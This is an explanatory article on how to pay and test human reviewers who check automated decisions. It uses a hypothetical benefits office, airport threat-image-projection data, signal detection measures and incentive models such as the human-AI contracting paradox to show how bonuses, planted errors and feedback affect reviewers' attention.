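# Performance bonuses for human reviewers of automated decisions: thresholds, gaming and effects on attention

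## What a reviewer decides and what a bonus can reward

Many organisations let software make routine decisions about people and have a member of staff, the reviewer, check each decision and either accept or override it. Sometimes the law requires this check. The work is repetitive, and because the software is usually right, a reviewer who has stopped reading leaves much the same record as one who reads everything. Some employers respond by inserting known errors and checking whether the reviewer finds them, and some attach money to the result. A performance bonus for reviewers is a payment on top of the wage that depends on some measure of how well they check.

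Suppose software at a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a week and gets 20 wrong, for example by refusing someone who meets the rules or by calculating a payment from the wrong year's income. Marta reviews all 1,000 decisions. Overriding a wrong decision is a catch, and accepting one is a miss. Overriding a correct decision is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct acceptance. In an ordinary week she makes 12 catches, 8 misses, 49 false alarms and 931 correct acceptances.

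Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of errors that Marta catches, here 12 in 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overrides, here 49 in 980, or 5%. Because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, even a 5% false alarm rate makes most of her overrides (49 of 61) mistaken.

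By a simple count, Marta makes things worse, because 943 decisions are right after her review and 980 would have been right if she had accepted everything. Whether the office should mind depends on what an override does. If it sends the claim to a colleague for a second look, the office does 61 second looks to correct 12 claims, which may be worthwhile. If her decision is final, she has corrected 12 claims but made 49 that were right wrong.

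All of this assumes that someone can tell which decisions are wrong, and miscalculated payments are easier to count than unjust refusals. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and point out that anyone looking for unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

### Sensitivity and criterion

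Tom reviews the same 1,000 claims and also catches 12 of the 20 errors, so his detection rate equals Marta's. But he overrides 294 of the 980 correct decisions, a false alarm rate of 30%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate the two routes. Each file gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the decision is wrong. Wrong decisions give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct decisions look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The criterion is the amount of evidence the reviewer needs before overriding a decision. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie for that reviewer, and therefore how well they can tell wrong decisions from right ones, regardless of how readily they override.

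The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, need only the detection rate H and the false alarm rate FA:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d' is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A positive criterion means caution about overriding. Marta's sensitivity is about 1.9 and her criterion about 0.7, while Tom's are about 0.8 and 0.1. Marta reads the files better and wants more evidence before she overrides a decision. Tom reads them less well but catches as many errors because he overrides more readily. Someone who overrode 60% of all decisions at random would also make 12 catches in an average week, with 588 false alarms and a sensitivity of zero.

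The formulas assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Real errors in benefit claims probably do not fit this pattern, since an arithmetic slip and a misread medical report hardly belong on the same scale, so the figures are a rough guide.

The distinction matters for pay because a reviewer can move the criterion at will. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers adjust it to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. Suppose Marta's manager starts to praise her for catches and she lowers her criterion from 0.7 to 0, with her sensitivity unchanged. She now catches about 17 errors instead of 12, and her false alarms rise from 49 to about 168. Her detection rate rises from 60% to 83%, although she understands the claims no better. Her employer may still want this, since the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious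 each kind of mistake is. But an employer who looks only at catches can't tell a reviewer who has started reading more carefully from one who has become more suspicious.

One remedy is to ask reviewers for reasons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as overseers, records a "right-reason hit" when the overseer rejects an error and names the requirement the error violated. Under a similar rule, the benefits office would credit Tom only for overrides where he had correctly written down what was wrong.

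### Why a person told to check may not check

Paul, at the next desk, accepts all 1,000 decisions. Laziness is one possible explanation. Another is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, divides the resulting errors into omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, where a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Paul risks an omission error if he never opens a file because the software raised no warning, and he makes a commission error if he reads a payslip that contradicts the software's income figure and signs anyway. Green also cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output, so telling Paul to be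 careful is unlikely to be enough.

The resulting harm is overreliance, which means accepting an automated decision when the reviewer's own judgement would have been better. In signal detection terms, this can happen in two ways. A reviewer who doesn't open the files has little evidence, so sensitivity falls. A reviewer who opens them but trusts the software over their contents has a high criterion for overruling it. Paul's record looks the same either way, but he would benefit from more reading time only if he used it, and from reassurance only if he had already seen the problem.

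A reviewer's workplace also affects whether they override a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) how operators hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers had the formal power to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, many employees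 passed notices without proper review while performance targets favoured the volume of notices over their accuracy.

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that organisations often buy such a system because they expect it to do better than human experts, then appoint those same experts to oversee it. Reviewers who know this have some reason to defer to the system. As the EDPS summarises their account, effective oversight requires a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. A bonus can influence intentions, but it can't supply a missing payslip, and it would not have given the Polish advisers permission to use a power their managers had forbidden them to use.

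### What the employer can see

An employer who wants to pay for careful checking has to be able to recognise it. The economist David Rahman illustrates the problem with a restaurant in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010). Ann, the owner, is too busy to check the till herself, so she hires Bob to tally it against the bills each night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will give the report that earns the bonus without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. Rahman's other example is airport X-ray inspectors, whose output is attention. Only they know whether they are studying the bags or daydreaming.

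The benefits office is in Ann's position. It can see that Marta opened a file, but not whether she thought about it. It also cannot see most natural errors (those the software makes by itself), because if it had a cheap way to find them, it would not need Marta. Claimants will appeal against some wrong refusals months later, but hardly anyone will appeal against an overpayment.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly tests Bob by sometimes taking money from the till herself. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

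A more formal version shows how large the payments have to be. A monitor called Robinson checks on a worker called Friday, and checking takes Robinson one unit of effort. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson gets 1/μ if he correctly reports work and 1/(1 − μ) if he correctly reports shirking. If μ is 98%, those payments are about 1.02 and 50. Robinson earns 2 on average if he checks, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he skips the check and always gives the same report, he also earns 1 on average, whichever report he chooses. He therefore gains nothing by guessing, and slightly larger payments would make checking strictly better. The payment for the rare answer has to be about 49 times the payment for the common one, because otherwise he would do better by always reporting work without checking.

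Ann's deal does not quite work for the benefits office. If the till came up short on a night when Ann had taken nothing, Bob would lose his wage by honestly reporting it. Reviewers would often be in that position if the software made 20 errors a week of its own. The office therefore has to pay reviewers for catching the errors it planted and deal with other overrides separately.

Overall accuracy is a weak basis for a bonus when the software rarely errs. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a reviewer who finds effort burdensome and whose employer cannot observe it. If the software errs with probability p and the reviewer corrects an error with probability q, the final output is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q). With Marta's figures that gives 1 − 0.02 × 0.4, or 99.2%. Her true accuracy is lower, at 94.3%, because she also raises false alarms, which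 the model leaves out. Even in the model, perfect effort raises accuracy by only two percentage points over no effort, which leaves the employer very little improvement to reward. To measure accuracy at all, the office must also know the right answer for at least a sample of claims.

### What the employer can count

The employer therefore has to base pay on a substitute that it can count and that it hopes goes along with careful checking. The table shows how Marta, Tom and Paul score on four such measures. The row on planted errors is based on the assumption that they are exactly as hard to spot as natural ones.

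| What the employer counts | Marta | Tom | Paul | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items processed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Whether anyone read the files |
| Agreement with the system | 93.9% | 69.4% | 100% | Whether the system was right |
| Overrides upheld on a recheck | 12 of 61 | 12 of 306 | None to recheck | Misses |
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 60% | 0% | False alarms, and natural errors unlike the planted ones |

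The number of items processed is the easiest measure to collect, but it is the worst indicator of how carefully a reviewer checked them. If the office pays Paul by the item, he can rush through his work by Tuesday and ask for more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs among the things that undermine oversight.

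Ranking reviewers by how often they agree with the system will expose one who clicks at random, since the system is right 98% of the time, but it will also put Paul first. By contrast, Green cites regulators' guidance under which a decision counts as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. A reviewer can satisfy that guidance by overriding a few claims picked at random. Green objects that people tend to override algorithms for the worse, and points to American judges who frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial and detain them instead. Neither a high nor a low number of overrides is good evidence of their quality.

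Agreement with a second reviewer is a better test, but a more expensive one. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, give the example of a website that hires people online to look for obscene images. Looking at an image costs the worker 2 cents' worth of time, and 5% of images are obscene. A worker who approves everything unseen will match a careful colleague 95% of the time, so looking raises the chance of payment by only 5 percentage points. The wage therefore has to be 40 cents an image to make up for the 2 cents of time. The example also assumes that the colleague looks, since two workers who approved everything unseen would always agree.

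To measure verified overrides, a senior colleague rechecks each claim that the reviewer has overridden and counts the ones where the reviewer was right. Of the four counts, only this one separates Marta from Tom in the way the office would want, because the recheck exposes false alarms. However, it leaves out the claims a reviewer accepts. Marta's 8 misses are among the 939 claims she accepted, and someone would have to review all of those again to find them. A reviewer who wants a perfect share of upheld overrides can override one blatant case a week and accept the rest without checking them.

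Planted errors let the employer check that pile, since it knows the right answers beforehand and can count misses as well as catches. Yin and colleagues call such items sentinel tasks. In their scheme, the employer makes the software give a wrong answer on a small random share of items and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The office can identify Paul at once from this count, but it can't tell Marta from Tom unless it also counts false alarms. The count measures attention to natural errors only as far as the planted ones resemble them.

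### Ways of turning a score into pay

After deciding what to count, an employer must choose how to turn the count into pay. A threshold bonus is a fixed sum paid only if a score reaches a set level, for instance $100 in any month when the reviewer catches at least 80% of the planted errors. Pay per catch is a set amount for each error caught, with no minimum number of catches. Linear pay rises by the same amount for every point of the score, so going from 60% to 61% earns as much as going from 90% to 91%. Ranking pays reviewers by their place among colleagues, however high or low the scores are. The employer can deduct money for false alarms under any of these schemes.

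The image example shows why a threshold is attractive. Bohren and Kravitz let the website hand out images in batches of ten, have a second worker repeat some of them, and pay only if every answer compared is satisfactory. A worker who approves one image without looking is wrong 5% of the time, but one who approves ten is wrong about at least one of them 40% of the time, and so stands to lose far more by not looking. The website's cost falls from 80 cents an image, when two workers review each one, to just under 10 cents.

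That saving depends on a worker who never makes a mistake when looking. Marta does look, but she catches only 60% of errors. If the office planted ten errors and paid the bonus only for catching all ten, she would earn it about once in 165 attempts.

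## How planted errors are made and what they measure

Airports have used software called threat image projection to plant test items in the work of their X-ray screeners since the 1990s. As at the benefits office, supervisors can't observe attention directly, and real bombs are too rare in luggage to judge a screener by. Researchers have analysed more than a million of these planted items, so airport screening is a good source of evidence on how useful scores on planted errors are.

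### From the image library to the record

The software draws on a library of X-ray pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited objects, which the industry calls fictional threat items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied a European airport that used two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, more than half of them showing bombs. Each object appeared in four pictures taken from different angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the pictures every year.

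While a screener works, the software picks a picture of a threat at random and lays it over the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, in a random position. Airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. Rapiscan Systems' *threat image projection* describes machines that let a supervisor change how often the items appear, how long the screener has to respond and which kinds of object are shown.

A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, its image disappears and the screener inspects the same bag again, since it could also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. A screener who doesn't press the button in time for a planted item gets a message about the miss. The software records each hit or miss under the screener's login, and airports often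 add up the results over six months. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate on planted items falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

The benefits office could similarly take a claim that the software had decided correctly, swap in the wrong year's income, and put the altered decision in Marta's queue. It would have to restore the correct decision afterwards whatever she answered, because otherwise a test she failed would cost a claimant money.

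Airports use a different method for checked luggage. The screeners often work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them a complete picture of a bag that isn't on the belt. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that this method lets experts choose the difficulty of each picture in advance and measure false alarms by including harmless bags.

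In cabin screening, by contrast, the software only records that a screener raised an alarm on a bag with no planted item. The screener may have found a real knife or, more often, a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners, but they couldn't tell how many were mistaken. An office that planted whole invented claims, some decided rightly and some wrongly, would avoid this problem and could distinguish Marta from Tom.

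### Screeners who checked a machine

Cabin screeners look at every bag themselves. Operators of the CTX 5000, a scanner for checked luggage that American airports began testing in the mid-1990s, had a job much closer to Marta's. The scanner took X-ray and CT images of each bag, analysed them for explosives, and cleared the bag if it found nothing suspicious. If it raised an alarm, an operator looked at the images, with the suspicious area outlined, and either cleared the bag or declared it suspect. The operator could therefore correct the machine's false alarms but not its misses, because operators never reviewed the bags it had cleared.

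*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to test planted images on this machine in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. In a pilot with four screeners, the software would insert an average of one planted bag for every 75 real ones, at unpredictable intervals. Eighty percent of the planted bags would show a bomb, and the rest would be harmless bags that set off the alarm.

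Strictly speaking, only the harmless bags were planted errors, because the machine was wrong to flag them and the operator should overrule it. The bombs tested whether an operator would overrule the machine when it was right, which is the more dangerous mistake in this job. The log would record who was on duty, what the planted bag contained, what the operator decided and when, so that supervisors could identify both kinds of mistake.

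The plan also included two checks on the images. The first compared the rate at which operators declared planted harmless bags suspect with the rate for passengers' bags that had set off a false alarm. If the rate was higher for the planted bags, the operators were probably reacting to some peculiarity of the pictures. The second was a memory test in the fourth week, using 16 images, half of which the operators had seen in the first week. The library was small, so the FAA needed to know how soon it could reuse an image.

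Separate tests with explosive devices in San Francisco showed why operators needed to be monitored. The National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography* gives the results as percentages of the certification standards, because the actual rates are classified. The machine alone reached 102% of the required detection rate but produced 150% of the permitted false alarms. After operators reviewed its alarms, detection fell to 89% of the required rate and false alarms fell to 5% of the permitted level.

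Cormier and Fobes explain that dividing the rate for machine and operator together by the rate for the machine alone isolates the operators' share. The operators upheld about 87% of the correct alarms (89 divided by 102), which means they cleared roughly one in eight of the devices the machine had found. They upheld only about 3% of the false alarms (5 divided by 150). These were open tests, but according to the National Academies' *Bulk Explosives Detection*, operators also lowered the detection rate in blind tests in San Francisco and Atlanta.

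The National Research Council's *Human Factors* (1999) criticised the FAA for certifying the machine without its operator and recommended testing the two together. It also supported planted threats as a source of feedback, because operators would otherwise learn only from the results of their own imperfect checks.

This proved difficult in practice. On the next model, the CTX 5500, the FAA put the typical rate at one planted image per 100 bags, but government auditors found much higher rates at three airports. One busy machine showed a planted image every six to ten bags, which gave its screeners a different task from those who expected a test every 100 bags. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) advised the FAA not to rely on the scores until it had standard procedures and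 had controlled access to the settings for long enough.

### How many items a score needs

A score is reliable if the same person would get a similar score on a different set of items. At a reliability of 0.8, 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and the rest from chance. Researchers commonly estimate reliability by splitting each person's items in half and correlating the scores on the two halves.

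Hofer and Schwaninger compared the detection rates of 333 cabin screeners on even and odd days. The correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and only 0.33 for seven months. Comparing consecutive periods of one to three months gave somewhat higher correlations, between 0.32 and 0.58. But among 74 screeners of checked luggage, the even-odd correlation was 0.70 for a single month and over 0.9 for six months or more.

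The researchers offer two explanations for the gap. First, the cabin items were so easy that almost everyone scored near the top, which left few differences to measure. Second, the cabin software put a random object in a random place in each bag it used, so one screener might get a gun in an empty holdall and another a knife under a hairdryer. For checked luggage, experts had placed each of 64 bombs in eight bags, graded by difficulty, and the bomb's position in each bag stayed the same.

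Buser and colleagues later had far more data from cabin screening: 1,199,838 planted items seen by 728 screeners over four years. They found that a standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, accurately predicted how reliability rose with the number of items:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the present score, and r₂ is the reliability of a score based on k times as many items. The table shows how many planted items each screener had to see to reach three levels of reliability.

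| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues cite the usual recommendations that reliability be at least 0.7 for comparing groups or getting a first impression, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, when the result has consequences for an individual. A bonus has such consequences, so an employer would want several hundred items per person. Under the CTX 5000 plan, each trainee would see at least 50 planted bags, a number that gave a reliability of only about 0.4 at the European airport.

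If the benefits office planted 20 errors a week among Marta's 1,000 claims, and its reviewers differed as much as the screeners did, it would need about 11 weeks to reach a reliability of 0.8 and about 24 weeks to reach 0.9. A four-week score, based on 80 errors, would have a reliability of about 0.6, so chance would strongly affect who earned a monthly bonus.

### Difficulty and likeness to the real thing

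The number of planted items needed to reach a given reliability doubled over the four years because screeners caught more and more of them. In the later periods the average detection rate rose above 90%, and the differences between screeners shrank. In the eighth half-year, no screener saw the 728 items needed for a reliability of 0.9. Buser and colleagues can't say whether the screeners had become better at the job or just more familiar with the pictures. Either way, they advise airports to replace the easiest items when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

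Items that nobody catches are just as useless for comparing people. For operator tests held away from the baggage line, Cormier and Fobes wanted most images to be moderately difficult, and planned to count the ones that everybody or nobody got right. The benefits office could test its planted errors the same way before basing bonuses on them.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting badly edited images. To test this, Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted items with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher, after adjusting for the type of item and the difficulty of the test. This is equivalent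 to a detection rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

This is decent evidence that planted items can be used to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, and it is stronger than the earlier evidence. Buser and colleagues mention work by Mitroff and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. But the new study covers only one airport, and covert tests, like planted items, are staged. Each screener took only two or three covert tests, too few to check any one person's score.

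The screeners also caught a larger share of planted items than of real objects in covert tests, so Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone with a score of 90% would detect 90% of actual threats. One likely reason for the gap is that many of the planted images look artificial, and a reviewer who can recognise a planted item doesn't have to search for it. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, which Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic.

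The benefits office could come closest to a covert test by having a senior colleague redo a random sample of claims without seeing the first reviewer's answers. If reviewers with high scores on planted errors also missed fewer natural ones, the office would have some reason to trust the scores. Modeling the planted errors on the software's real mistakes, in roughly the same proportions, would help. Fifty planted errors that all used the wrong income year would show whether Marta checks the income year, but not whether she would notice a misread medical report.

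### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) traces the finding to experiments by Wolfe and colleagues from 2005 and 2007, and reports a laboratory study with airport screeners that confirmed it. Airports use threat image projection partly to counteract this effect.

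Signal detection theory gives one reason to expect the effect. If a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

where p is the prevalence, d' is the reviewer's sensitivity and ln is the natural logarithm. Marta's sensitivity is about 1.9. If half of all decisions were wrong, her best criterion would be 0 and she would miss 17% of the errors. If 2% were wrong, as they are at the benefits office, it would be about 2.0 and she would miss 86%. At that prevalence nearly every suspicious-looking file turns out to be fine, so overriding is rarely a good bet.

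If the office replaces 20 correct decisions with planted errors, prevalence doubles to 4%. The best criterion falls to about 1.7 and the detection rate rises from 14% to 23%, without any bonus or any improvement in how well Marta reads the files. Marta is actually much less cautious than the criterion in this calculation, since she catches 60% of errors at a prevalence of 2%. The example only shows which way planting is likely to push a reviewer who notices that errors have become more common.

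The prevalence experiments also raised doubts about d'. Buser reports that X-ray images do not fit its assumption of equal spread, because bags with a threat vary more than harmless ones. Several studies put the spread for harmless bags at about 0.6 times the spread for bags with a threat. Buser recommends a related measure, dₐ, which allows for the difference.

If benefit claims had the same uneven spread, d' could mislead an employer. Suppose Marta became more willing to override decisions, so that her false alarm rate rose from 5% to 30%, while her ability to read the files stayed the same. Her detection rate would rise from 60% to about 82%, but her d' would drop from 1.9 to about 1.4. An employer who had just introduced a bonus might conclude that it had made her worse at reading files.

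Anyone testing a bonus therefore has to separate its effect from that of the planted errors. If the office introduces both together and the detection rate rises, it can't tell which caused the increase. It needs a second group that gets no bonus but sees the same planted errors, at the same rate and with the same feedback. The difference between the two groups is then the effect of the bonus. A third group with no planted errors would show the effect of planting alone.

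That last group has no score on planted errors, so the office would need another test for all the groups. The CTX 5000 plan used a separate test of 15 real and 15 false alarms before and after the weeks of planted images. Cormier and Fobes admit that half of the alarms in such a test are real, and that such a high prevalence can change how readily people flag. The office could avoid this by redoing a random sample of ordinary claims from each group, but at a prevalence of 2% the sample would have to be large to contain enough errors.

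### Hidden tests and tests with feedback

Airport screeners know that the software tests them, but they learn which bags contained a planted item only after they have responded or run out of time. Employers of paid online workers usually never reveal which questions are tests, known as gold questions, and use the answers only to score people. If employers instead tell workers their results during the job, the test becomes a form of training.

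In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues compared the second approach with several other ways of improving work, including bonuses. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to draw a box around every face in a photograph. Some photographs contained as many as 14 faces, and workers missed a larger share of the faces in photographs that had more of them.

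They tried paying more for photographs with more faces, paying a bonus after the task, splitting the work into smaller steps, and passing each photograph from one worker to the next for improvement. Quality rose only when they inserted test photographs at regular intervals and gave the workers feedback on their accuracy as they went along.

Hettiachchi and colleagues then found that testing people both at the start and throughout the job worked better than doing either alone, and that attaching warnings and bonuses to the results improved quality further. Their final design adjusted the testing during the job and sorted workers into tiers with different consequences. It raised the accuracy of the boxes by 7.5% over the original task and by 5.7% over the simplest version with feedback. The simplest feedback therefore gained a little under 2%, and most of the improvement came from the better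 schedule and the consequences together.

A plausible explanation is that someone who has overlooked three faces in a crowd doesn't know it, and the promise of a bonus doesn't help them find out. But this doesn't show that bonuses need feedback to work. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite other experiments in which higher pay improved online work, at least where extra time or effort could improve the result. Their task also differs from Marta's, because the workers had no automated decision to accept, and faces are much more common in photographs of people than errors are in her queue.

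Feedback shows reviewers what planted errors look like, and the choice of examples can bias how they judge everything else. Buser and colleagues mention another risk at airports, where a screener who has just learned that an alarm was not a planted item may assume that the bag is safe. Marta might make the same mistake if the software told her that a claim she had queried was not a test.

The benefits office could reduce these problems by keeping two sets of planted errors. It would explain one set to reviewers straight away, as training, and use only the other to calculate the bonus. At the end of the bonus period, it could show Marta the errors she had missed so that she could dispute any she thought were correct decisions. It would then have to write new errors.

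## Why attention costs more as the system gets more reliable

Paying reviewers for correct decisions rewards what the employer wants and avoids the work of writing, disguising and replacing planted errors. But when the software is rarely wrong, nearly all of that money goes to decisions that would have been correct anyway.

### Paying for correct decisions

In the model that Yin and colleagues use, the reviewer chooses an amount of effort e between 0 and 1. The reviewer's detection rate q rises with effort and reaches 100% at full effort. Effort has a cost c(e) in time and tedium, and each extra bit of effort adds more to this cost than the last. As before, p is the probability that the software errs.

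Suppose the employer pays R for every decision that is correct after review. The reviewer's expected pay, minus the cost of effort, is

R[1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

A little more effort raises the detection rate by q'(e), the slope of q, and raises the cost by c'(e). The reviewer does best by adding effort until the gain and the cost balance:

R p q'(e) = c'(e)

The error rate p appears on the left because careful reading changes the outcome only when the software has made a mistake. If the software errs half as often, the employer has to double R to get the same effort.

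Suppose the office wants Paul, who accepts all 1,000 decisions a week unread, to catch half of the errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, let q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, measured in dollars. Paul then needs an effort of 0.5, which is a burden equivalent to 12.5 cents per claim. The condition becomes Rp = e, so with an error rate p of 2%, the office has to pay R = 0.5/0.02 = $25 for each correct decision. After his review, 99% of decisions would be correct, and the office would expect to pay $24.75 a claim, or $24,750 a week.

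Paul could collect $24.50 of that $24.75 by continuing to accept everything, so only the last 25 cents gives him a reason to read. In Bohren and Kravitz's image example, the wage would likewise have to be $2 instead of 40 cents if only 1% of the images were obscene instead of 5%.

In theory, a fine would cost the office much less. If it charged Paul $25 for each error he let through, he would have the same reason to read, and his wage would only have to cover the fines he expected (25 cents a claim) and his effort (12.5 cents). But a single missed error would cost him the wages for about 67 claims. Yin and colleagues rule out negative payments, and the high cost of attention in their model depends on that assumption.

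### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes three ways an organisation might rationally respond, even when a person and the software together would give the best results. The organisation can limit or delay its use of the software, let the software run unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose less reliable software to keep people engaged.

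Under pay per correct decision, an office can save money by choosing less accurate software. Suppose each wrong decision costs the office $1,000 in appeals and repayments. Software that errs 2% of the time then costs $20 a claim if nobody checks it. Getting Paul's full attention would cost $50 a claim, and partial attention would also cost more than it saved. With software that errs 10% of the time, full attention costs only $10 a claim, and in this model it catches every error. The office would therefore save $10 a claim by using the less accurate software.

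Some evidence suggests that people pay less attention to better systems. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI assistance. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with a weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and more critical.

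*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Yet they gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. The drop in effort fits the model, but it could also happen without any calculation about pay, if people simply relax around a system they trust.

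Reviewers need a smaller bonus to stay attentive if they know where the software is likely to fail. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative therefore recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over uniformly reliable ones. Suppose 18 of the 20 weekly errors at the benefits office occur among the 100 claims that include a medical report. The software errs on 18% of those claims, so the office could get the same effort from Paul for $2.78 per correct decision. It would spend about $253 a week to correct 9 errors, while having him check every claim would cost $24,750 and correct 10.

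Agarwal and colleagues' experiment led them to a similar policy. The best arrangement left cases to the AI when it was confident and gave uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Its weakness is that nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. In the benefits example, two errors a week would get through, and they might be the two that do the most harm.

### Other ways of paying for accuracy

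Yin and colleagues prove that the problem is not confined to a flat rate per correct decision. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct decisions, and the reviewer is risk-neutral (meaning that only average pay matters to them), expected pay per item must be at least

C / p

where C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. They describe Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this one.

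Random spot checks reduce the cost of rechecking but not the cost of the bonus. Suppose the office rechecks one in twenty of Paul's decisions and pays him only for those that prove correct. The software will have been right in about 98% of these too. To keep his effort at 0.5, the office would have to pay $500 for each correct decision in the sample, so its expected bonus bill would still be $24.75 a claim. Test questions with known answers have the same problem if the office draws them at random from ordinary claims, because Paul can usually pass by accepting the software's answer.

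A second theorem covers more elaborate rules, including bonus tiers and pay for agreeing with colleagues. Provided that pay depends only on which final decisions are correct, and never falls when one more is correct, a risk-neutral reviewer's expected pay per item must be at least

C log(1/p)

with a different constant C. This also grows without limit as p shrinks, but far more slowly. In Paul's case C is 0.25, which gives a minimum of about 98 cents a claim when the software errs 2% of the time and $1.73 when it errs 0.1% of the time. Under the flat rate, the same improvement in the software would raise the cost from $24.75 to $499.75.

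The logarithm comes from how pay must rise with accuracy. As the software improves, the same attention changes final accuracy by less, so each fraction of a percentage point must earn the reviewer more. The minimum pay must rise as much between 99% and 99.5% accuracy as between 90% and 95%, because both steps halve the number of errors.

The theorem is weaker than it appears, because its proof assumes a single pay scale that must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can design a scale for it. For example, the office could pay Paul about $41 for each batch of 50 claims that has no errors after his review. At an effort of 0.5, he would earn this about 60% of the time, at an average cost of 50 cents a claim. If the software erred only 0.1% of the time, a suitable bonus on batches of 1,000 would also cost about 50 cents a claim.

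A reviewer who reads carelessly risks losing the whole payment, as with Bohren and Kravitz's batches of images. But the office would have to check all 50 decisions before it could pay.

### Paying for planted errors

With planted errors, the employer can choose how often effort matters. If it plants an error in each item with probability ρ and pays a bonus b only for correcting one, the reviewer in Yin and colleagues' model does best by choosing the effort at which

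ρ u(b) q'(e) = c'(e)

Here u(b) is how much the bonus is worth to the reviewer. The condition no longer depends on p, the software's own error rate. Paul doesn't know which claims contain planted errors, so he has to give ordinary claims the same attention, however reliable the software becomes.

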